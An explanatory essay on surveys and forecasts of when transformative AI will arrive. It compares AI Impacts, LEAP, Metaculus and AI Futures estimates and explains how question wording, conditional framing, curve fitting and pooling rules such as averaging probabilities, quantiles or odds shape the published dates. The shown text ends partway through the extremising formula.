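# Averaged expert and forecaster estimates of when transformative AI arrives, and what causal models add to them

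## The published figures and who produced them

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has a settled theory of when it will arrive, so researchers collect opinions by surveying people who publish on AI or by running panels and websites where forecasters enter probabilities. They combine the answers into an aggregate forecast, which is one probability distribution or one date for the whole group. Journalists and policymakers mostly quote the date. A few small groups instead write down what they think drives AI progress, quantify it, and calculate when AI should reach a given level of ability.

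Averaged estimates and causal models can produce very different dates. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that works from a causal model. On 10 November, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported the news in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

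Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are for different events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The AI Futures event is narrower, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world with no AI. The panel's 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, while the 2027 forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The two forecasts were also made six months apart, during a period of fast progress.

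A gap remains even after allowing for these differences. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In terms of ability, that standard is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, yet the median expert on the panel gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

### What a median year is

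A forecaster who takes the question seriously gives a probability distribution over years rather than a single date, meaning that she assigns probabilities to the different times the event might happen. Suppose she gives some AI milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2030, 30% by 2035, 50% by 2040, 70% by 2060 and 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% is for "later, or never". Her five numbers are points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event has happened by each year and so can flatten but never fall. Her probability for a period is the cumulative probability at its end minus the cumulative probability at its start. She therefore gives a 20% chance to the five years from 2036 to 2040 (50% minus 30%), and also 20% to the twenty years from 2041 to 2060.

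Her median year is 2040, the year by which her curve reaches 50%. She gives only about a 4% chance to the event happening in 2040 itself, and she would not be surprised to see it in 2033. A second forecaster who gives 1% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 95% by 2045 has the same median but thinks the event is ten times less likely by 2030 than she does. A report that printed only "2040" for each would hide this disagreement, which matters to a government deciding what rules it needs by 2030.

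Forecasters use the median partly because they can't calculate an ordinary average when some of the probability is on "never". The first forecaster, for example, puts a fifth of hers on "later, or never". Another possible summary is the mode, the most likely year. For AI it often falls before the median, because the curve has a long tail of late years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, was a modal forecast, and that its authors' median was later. The year in the scenario's title is therefore not the year by which they thought the odds were even.

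Whether a forecast is conditional matters as much as how it is summarized. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. The median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the second, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so 2050 is the median year only on the condition that the panel reaches agreement before 2100. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the conditional median. This arithmetic is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, and no actual panelist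 need hold both.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the aggregate forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Either date is a fair description of the forecast, but the 10% date can be more informative.

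Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplied only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a continuous distribution to each person's three points and combined the distributions into one, and both steps required judgement.

### Who answered

Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive commonly come from four kinds of source. An expert survey is a questionnaire that researchers send to people they chose for their knowledge of a field. A forecasting site is a public website where users enter probabilities and can revise them at any time, and the site computes a running aggregate. A superforecaster panel is a group of people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. A causal model is an explicit account of what drives AI progress and how, which one can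 use to compute an arrival date and see what would change it.

The oldest figure still in circulation comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers sent a brief questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They got 170 replies. The median respondent gave an even chance that, by 2040, a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The sample was not neutral, because two of the four groups were drawn from conferences on AI, and only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied.

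AI Impacts built its surveys to avoid that problem. It writes to every author it can reach at a fixed set of leading publication venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 AI Impacts widened the set to six. Katja Grace, who leads the project, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the 2023 survey sent about 20,000 invitations and had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the project paid people to take part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results as a preprint, and the paper by Sandkühler and colleagues is the journal version.

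To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to a random fraction of respondents, so each date is based on fewer people than the headline sample size. The preprint's count for the HLMI question was 1,714, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*. Because the assignment is random, it doesn't bias the result, and 1,714 is still a very large sample of a specialized profession.

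Grace compares the survey's 15% response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. AI Impacts also looked up what it could about the people who did not respond. Women responded at about 66% of the base rate. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and as a group they expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have produced a date slightly earlier than 2047.

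*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats a separate concern from AI Impacts itself that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented. If optimists are more likely to go into AI research, this problem would remain even if everyone invited responded.

The fourth survey in the series went out in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates moved earlier. Todd cites its finding that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the Millennium problems.

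The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has also run two panels. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated threats to humanity in teams. For one question, the organizers counted AGI as having arrived if the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the second author of the 2012–13 survey, would affirm that it exists. The superforecasters' median probabilities were about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which puts their median year in the second half of the century.

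The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Every month the institute puts the same new questions to these experts, to superforecasters and to members of the public. The forecast of 2050 comes from the eighth wave. With a standing panel, unlike a fresh survey, a change in the figure can be traced to the same people changing their minds. LEAP's experts disagree widely. When the institute asked them in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

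Metaculus is the forecasting site that people cite most often on this subject. Anyone can join and forecast. Its main AGI question is when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. As The Decoder explained in July 2023, the system must pass a Turing test in which the questioner actively tries to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many subjects, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. A copy of the question page that the Longterm Wiki stored in spring 2026 shows about 1,800 forecasters and an estimate of August 2032.

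The table marks every figure from before 2026 as "history". These figures record what people thought at the time and shouldn't be quoted as current opinion.

| Source | Who answered | When | Event | Median year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four expert groups | 2012–13 | Machine can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | History |
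| AI Impacts | 352 authors at two AI venues | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | History |
| AI Impacts | 738 authors at two venues | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | History |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 89 superforecasters (80 experts also took part) | 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 (superforecasters) | History |
| Metaculus, via The Decoder | Site users | July 2023 | First general AI system announced | October 2031 | History |
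| Sandkühler and colleagues (AI Impacts) | 2,778 authors at six venues | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | History |
| AI Impacts, via Todd | 1,580 authors at leading venues | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | History |
| Metaculus, via Longterm Wiki | About 1,800 site users | Spring 2026 | First general AI system announced | August 2032 | Current |
| LEAP, wave 8, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel (339 members in 2025) and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, both if before 2100 | Current |

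Not all rows in the table are comparable, because they forecast different events, as the "Event" column shows. The December 2024 entry, for example, is about mathematics, not HLMI. Even within one survey, the choice of event can affect the estimate more than any other factor. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about full automation of labor, when for every occupation machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than humans. This sounds close to HLMI, but its aggregate median was 2116.

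### How the figures moved from 2016 to 2026

The researchers' date hardly moved in six years. The preprint's own comparison, quoted by thezvi, gives 2061 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first announced the 2022 figure as 2059, and both numbers are still in circulation. The rise from Müller and Bostrom's 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers lost confidence, because AI Impacts had asked different people about a much stricter event.

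Then in fourteen months the HLMI median fell by thirteen years, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor fell by forty-eight, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during those months. The questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were nearly identical to those of the year before, so the wording did not cause the fall. But the respondents came from six venues instead of two, so some of the fall could in principle reflect new people rather than changed minds. AI Impacts stressed in its summary that respondents still disagreed a lot, and a shift of thirteen years is small compared with the spread among individual researchers' estimates.

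Metaculus users changed their estimate sooner than the surveyed researchers did, and by much more. In mid-2022 they expected the general AI system in mid-2057, close to the researchers' estimate. By July 2023, The Decoder reported, their estimate was October 2031. It then stopped getting earlier, and in spring 2026 it was August 2032, ten months later than the July 2023 estimate, despite nearly three years of rapid progress. The expected wait still fell from a little over eight years to a little over six.

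Superforecasters began as the most sceptical of these groups. In 2022 they gave AGI about a 21% chance of arriving by 2050. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance of it by 2047 if it does arrive this century, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The two surveys asked about different events and not all the respondents were the same, so the doubling is only indicative. A cleaner comparison within LEAP also shows a rise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'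 from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

A small group of AI Futures forecasters made the latest revision in autumn 2026. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish AI Futures forecaster, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, everyone who wrote the update expected one in 2027. LEAP's eighth wave closed on 11 May, before the evidence that moved the AI Futures forecasters existed, so its experts' estimate of 2050 doesn't show how they would have reacted to that evidence.

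Each of these dates combines the answers of hundreds or thousands of people, which often differ by decades. The date also depends on the choice of question, fitted curve and rule for combining the answers. Anyone using it needs to ask how it was produced, and whether it is evidence of when transformative AI will arrive or only a record of what a certain group thought when surveyed.

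## What event is being dated, and how the wording changes the answer

"Human-level AI" has no agreed meaning, so each survey or forecasting site has its own definition. The definitions differ mainly in whether the AI must do physical work, how much it may cost, and whether it must be possible to build, already announced, or on sale.

### What each definition requires

HLMI and FAOL, the two events in the AI Impacts surveys, cover physical as well as mental work. Sandkühler and colleagues report that both questions told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both events would therefore have happened if machines could do every job, even if employers had not yet bought any of the machines.

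The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question for its LEAP panel leaves out physical work and sets a looser cost limit. It compares the AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if professionals later improve by using AI tools. The system must be on sale, but nobody has to buy it. A footnote to the institute's post instead describes a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That description sets the human standard above the 90th percentile and omits the cost limit.

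Metaculus has two AGI questions, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls "weak" and "strong". The strong one is the question with the car-assembly test and the August 2032 estimate. The weak one has easier criteria and no robotics test.

| Event | Physical work | Cost limit | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, every task | Cheaper than human workers | Machines can do it; adoption doesn't matter |
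| FAOL | Yes, every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | Someone could build the machines; adoption doesn't matter |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Up to five times the cost of human labor | The system is on sale, and most panelists agree that it is AGI |
| Metaculus, strong | Yes, an assembly test | None | Someone announces a system that passes the tests |
| Metaculus, weak | No | None | Someone announces a system that passes the tests |

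None of these events requires anyone to use the AI. Transformative AI requires adoption on a huge scale, so each of the five dates is at best the date of a precondition.

Sources define HLMI differently. It can also stand for "human-level machine intelligence", which *Forecasting AI Progress*, another survey of machine-learning researchers, defines as machines collectively being able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median of 2030 among people who entered its 2025 forecasting exercise. That date isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2047, because the AI Impacts definition includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

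Definitions don't explain every difference, though. LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI in nearly every respect, since it requires no physical work, has a looser cost limit, and leaves a tenth of the tasks in each occupation to humans, so it should arrive first. But in 2026 the LEAP experts gave a median of 2050, three years later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The LEAP median is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which can only make it earlier. The requirements that the system be on sale and that the panel agree could delay the date somewhat. The two groups also consist of different people, so nobody can tell how much of the reversal comes from the questions and how much from the respondents. Separating the two would take an experiment that gives similar people different wordings.

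### Tasks and occupations: 2047 and 2116

AI Impacts has run that experiment in each of its surveys. In 2023 it randomly gave some respondents the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, which 774 people answered. The random assignment means the two groups should hold much the same views, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 must come from the questions.

The definitions, read literally, do not allow this gap. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. FAOL's wording is also weaker, requiring only that machines "could be built". The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. thezvi asks whether the researchers expect humanity to have AI that does everything better and then "sit on that for several generations".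 No single respondent has to believe this, since each answered only one of the questions, but two random halves of one profession should not differ by 69 years on nearly the same event.

The gap also appeared in surveys before 2023. The FAOL median was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 75 years after that survey's HLMI median, and 2164 in the 2022 survey, 104 years after that survey's HLMI median. Sandkühler and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the question blocks besides the definitions.

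One difference is that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a world war or a collapse of research funding should therefore ignore that risk when dating HLMI but include it when dating FAOL, which would make the FAOL date later. When Adamczewski recomputed the curves with the original method, FAOL had a 20% chance by 2051, when HLMI was already a little above 50%. If the two events are the same and only the condition separates the estimates, a rough calculation implies that respondents thought a major disruption before 2051 was at least 60% likely (1 minus 20/50). That is implausibly high, so the condition can account for only part of the gap.

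The other difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked when machines could take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to estimate when that would happen. They had therefore already considered a hard case when they reached FAOL. The HLMI respondents read "every task" without this preparation, and may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one. If so, the FAOL respondents had thought harder about what "all" includes, which would favor the later date. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of the HLMI respondents the same preliminary questions first.

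Some respondents may also have misread the question. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the instruction to think about feasibility. If researchers reviewing forecasting methods could take "full automation of labor" to mean that machines have actually replaced the workers, survey respondents could too.

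### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also randomised the form of the question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, it gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. In the fixed-years framing, it gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the event was within each. Each person kept the same framing throughout the survey. The framing should make no difference to someone with a definite cumulative distribution in mind, because they would be reading points off the same curve either way.

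It makes a large one. The table gives the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them, before any curve-fitting.

| Question | Median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within set periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

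Respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of having arrived gave a median answer of 20 years, or 2043. When respondents were instead asked for the probability at given numbers of years, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. Sandkühler and colleagues find the same doubling after fitting curves to the answers, with 17 years in the first (fixed-probabilities) framing and 34 in the second (fixed-years) framing. The published estimate of 2047 comes from pooling the two.

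The effect also appears for nearer, clearly defined events. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier as the year when that chance reaches 50%. Fixed years produced later dates than fixed probabilities in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw medians under both framings, so it does not come from the statistical processing. The median time to even odds is 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, and the median chance within 20 years is 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

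These effects are large for anyone comparing forecasts from different sources. Switching between framings moves the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which made news. LEAP asks its panelists for the year they expect AGI, which resembles the framing that gives earlier dates. If LEAP's experts react to wording as AI Impacts' respondents did, asking them for the chance of AGI by 2050 would get an answer below 50%.

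### The conditions inside LEAP's question

LEAP's 2050 is a forecast of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not of when it will exist. A panelist who thinks her colleagues will be slow to agree should give a later year than the one in which she expects AGI. This distinction is easy to miss, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misreported an earlier question about what the panel would say. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

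The other complication is the condition that the panel agrees before 2100. Removing it moves the experts' median from 2050 to about 2057, but the size of the shift depends on how likely a forecaster thinks agreement this century is. For a forecaster who is certain of it, the median stays at 2050. A forecaster who accepts the same conditional dates but gives agreement a 60% chance reaches an unconditional 50% only when her conditional probability reaches 83%, which is after 2065. If she gives agreement less than a 50% chance, she has no median year before 2100, although she would still answer 2050 to the second part of the question.

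The reliability of the 2057 figure depends on how panelists' answers to the two parts are correlated. For example, three imaginary panelists might put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 90%, 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. If the panelist who is most confident of AGI this century also expects it soonest, and the least confident expects it latest, the three unconditional chances for 2050 are about 86%, 40% and 6%, so the median is also 40%. If the most confident panelist instead expects it latest and the least confident expects it soonest, the chances are 19%, 40% and 27%, and the median drops to 27%. The first pattern seems likelier, since people who are bullish about AI tend to give high answers to both parts, and in that case multiplying the medians introduces little error.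 The institute could settle the matter by multiplying each panelist's own two answers before taking the median.

### Whether respondents have a stable opinion

A careful reader can undo LEAP's condition with arithmetic. The framing effects in the AI Impacts surveys are harder to correct for, because nobody knows which wording, if any, captures what researchers really think. Researchers may have no settled view to capture. Most machine-learning researchers have no professional reason to work out when all labor becomes automatable, and they may make up a number on the spot from cues in the question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". Alternatively, researchers may have a real but vague expectation that each wording distorts differently, so that several wordings together come closer to it than any one alone. The survey's design roughly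 follows this reasoning. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace lists inconsistency across framings among the survey's main limitations and writes that the team uses multiple framings to mitigate it.

The two accounts predict different survey results. If researchers have a vague but real expectation, a given wording should distort it in much the same way each time it is used, and news about AI should move the answers to every wording in the same direction. Groups that differ in outlook should also keep differing from one survey to the next. If researchers have no such expectation, their answers should follow the cues in the question, and there is no reason for the dates from different wordings to move together.

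Much of the evidence suggests that the forecasts reflect a real expectation. The fixed-years framing gave later dates in all three surveys, which points to a consistent bias rather than random answers. In all three, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier. Both shifts were statistically significant even when only respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing were counted, so pooling the two framings cannot explain them. Even the fixed-years framing put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, closer than the 37 years in the pooled forecast a year before.

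The change from 2016 to 2022 fits less well. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Two questions that measure the same expectation should not diverge like that, although FAOL dates a century or more away are bound to be erratic.

Researchers' answers seem to contain a real signal about whether they expect AI sooner than they used to, and about which groups expect it soonest. The case for using them to estimate a date is much weaker. Averaging over wordings removes their distortions only if the distortions cancel, and nothing in the surveys shows that they do. The average also depends on which wordings go into it. The question about tasks (HLMI) gives 2047 on its own, while Adamczewski's preferred analysis, which weights it equally with the question about occupations (FAOL), gives 2073. Adamczewski argues that anyone who refuses to combine these two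 questions because their answers differ should also refuse to combine fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, which AI Impacts has always combined.

A direct test would ask the same people both questions, some months apart. If those who give early dates for HLMI also give early dates for FAOL, they have an opinion about timing that holds under either wording. AI Impacts cannot run this test on its existing data, because it asked each person about only one of the two events, but a standing panel such as LEAP could run it.

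### Which figure people quote

Readers rarely learn that there are two dates. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint of the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. One gave both, and the other six gave only the HLMI date, which is 69 years earlier. Seven articles are a small sample, but none gave only the later date.

Press coverage can have the same tilt even when the reporter has read the paper properly. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* has the HLMI result in its headline and mentions 2116 only in the body, although the paper's abstract gives both dates.

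## Turning many answers into one distribution

AI Impacts' 2047 date depends very little on the type of curve analysts fitted to each respondent's three answers. The rule for combining the curves matters much more, especially for the years when the forecast reaches a low or high probability. Statisticians disagree about which rule is best.

### From three answers to a curve

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. An analyst needs her whole cumulative distribution to find her probability for a year in between, or to combine her answers with those of someone who was asked the fixed-years version of the question.

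Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. They removed sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, a mistake that 196 people made at least once. They read an answer such as "2033" as 10 years, and they recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years. Then they fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three points. Its density at *t* years after the survey is proportional to

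t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where *k* sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. For each person, the software chose the *k* and θ that minimize the sum of squared gaps between her three stated probabilities and the curve's probabilities at the same years.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The mismatch is harmless for the respondent above, since the gamma curve through her 50% and 90% points gives about 9% at five years, where she said 10%. But Adamczewski found that when no gamma curve comes close to all three points, minimizing squared gaps tends to match two of them and miss the 10% or the 90% point badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), and the fitted curve gave 99.98% (odds of several thousand to 1). The squared gap is no larger than if the curve had given 60% where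 a respondent said 50%, because both miss by ten percentage points. More than 15% of the fits looked extremely poor.

Adamczewski tried two repairs. One was to replace the squared gaps with the log loss,

−Σ [p · log F + (1 − p) · log(1 − F)]

where *p* is the stated probability and *F* the curve's probability at the same year. This penalizes a curve heavily for being almost certain where the respondent had doubts. The other repair was to use more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, and nor did other standard families of curves.

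Adamczewski attributes the small effect partly to most of the fits being acceptable, but does not fully understand it. Another reason is probably that AI Impacts averages probabilities, so moving one person from 90% to 99.98% changes the mean of 1,714 people by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if 15% of respondents were off by ten points in the same direction, the mean would move by only 1.5 points.

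Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives. Recording "never" as 100,000,000 years works around this by keeping that probability out of any period readers care about.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Imagine everyone's curves on one chart, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. AI Impacts combines them vertically. For each year *t*, it takes the mean of everyone's probability that the event has happened by then:

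F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Statisticians call this the linear pool. An analyst can also combine the curves horizontally, by taking each probability *p* and averaging the years at which people's curves reach it:

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

Here Q₁(p) is the year by which the first person gives the event probability *p*. This is quantile averaging.

Averaging probabilities and averaging years can give very different results. Suppose two forecasters have bell-shaped distributions, one centered on 2035 and the other on 2065, each with a standard deviation of three years. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two humps, almost no probability around 2050, and a standard deviation of about 15 years. Averaging their years gives a single bell centered on 2050 with a standard deviation of three years. Under this second forecast, the event is nearly certain to happen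 within a decade of 2050, and the most likely year is one that both forecasters think almost impossible. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) uses a similar pair of curves to show that averaging years, unlike averaging probabilities, preserves the shape of the individual distributions.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that averaging probabilities and averaging years always give the same mean, and that averaging years always gives the narrower distribution. Narrower can be better, because averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters (those whose 70% predictions, for example, come true 70% of the time) produces a distribution that is too wide, as *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) likewise finds that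 averaging probabilities tends to increase spread. The resulting distribution includes each person's own uncertainty plus the differences between people. Some of those differences exist only because people know different things, and someone with all their knowledge would be less uncertain than the averaged distribution implies.

The evidence on which method works better is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, and averaging years did better, even where the averaged probabilities were already overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which averaging years also did better when individual forecasts had large biases. But in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) examined 49 studies of experts' estimates of quantities, and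 the averaged-years distribution failed a standard test of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of them. *Angular Combining* treats the choice as one to settle with data in each application, and proposes averaging at an angle between vertical (averaging probabilities) and horizontal (averaging years).

Economists can settle this question for growth forecasts because growth figures come out every quarter, but nobody can settle it that way for HLMI. The case for averaging years also looks weaker for HLMI, because the researchers' dates differ by decades, like those of the two forecasters above, and a narrow distribution in the middle would hide that disagreement.

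In practice, a few very late answers also dominate a mean of years, because nobody can expect HLMI sooner than now but there is no limit on how late someone can expect it. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years, while the mean answer was about 508,000 years. Roughly 387 people got that version of the question, so each "never" recorded as 100,000,000 years adds about 258,000 years to the mean, and two such answers would account for the whole figure. A mean of probabilities avoids this problem because someone who answers "never" contributes a probability of about zero for 2100, whether the analyst records the answer as a million years or a billion.

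Adamczewski found that taking the median vertically (the middle probability at each year) gives the same curve as taking it horizontally (the middle year at each probability). This is easy to see when the number of people is odd and every curve rises steadily. A person's probability for 2040 is at least 30% exactly when their curve reaches 30% by 2040. So most people are at or above 30% in 2040 exactly when most people's 30% year is 2040 or earlier, and the two medians agree.

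### Averaging odds

Suppose three people give HLMI a 2%, a 20% and an 80% chance by 2040. The mean is 34% and the median is 20%. Another rule works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ · o₂ · … · oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

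This is the geometric mean of odds. The three people's odds are about 0.0204, 0.25 and 4. Their product is 0.0204, and its cube root is 0.273, which gives a pooled probability of about 21%. Suppose the most sceptical person says 0.1% instead of 2%.

| Rule | 2%, 20%, 80% | 0.1%, 20%, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 34% | 33% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 9% |

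The sceptic's odds against HLMI by 2040 rose from 49:1 to 999:1, a factor of twenty. If she is calibrated, she needs strong evidence to give odds like that. The mean and the median ignore nearly all of that evidence, so the geometric mean's sensitivity to her answer is useful here. But if she typed "0.1" only to mean "very unlikely", that sensitivity is a flaw, because a carelessly chosen number has more than halved the group's forecast.

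The choice of averaging method also depends on why people disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, but the post argues for averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%. That is correct if each expert is equally likely to be the one with the right number. If both experts are competent and have different evidence, working with odds makes more sense, because independent pieces of evidence multiply odds. The survey's respondents moved their HLMI dates by 17 years when the form of the question changed, so probably few of them could tell a 2% chance from a 0.1% chance.

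### Extremising

When people hold different evidence, any kind of average of their probabilities can be too close to 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after seeing an independent piece of evidence. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 70%. But someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, a probability of about 93%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average of differing forecasts is not equivalent to a forecast based on all the forecasters' information. They conclude that analysts should extremise the average, which for a probability usually means moving it away from 50%.

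The usual formula, from Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is

t(p) = p^a / [p^a + (1 − p)^a]

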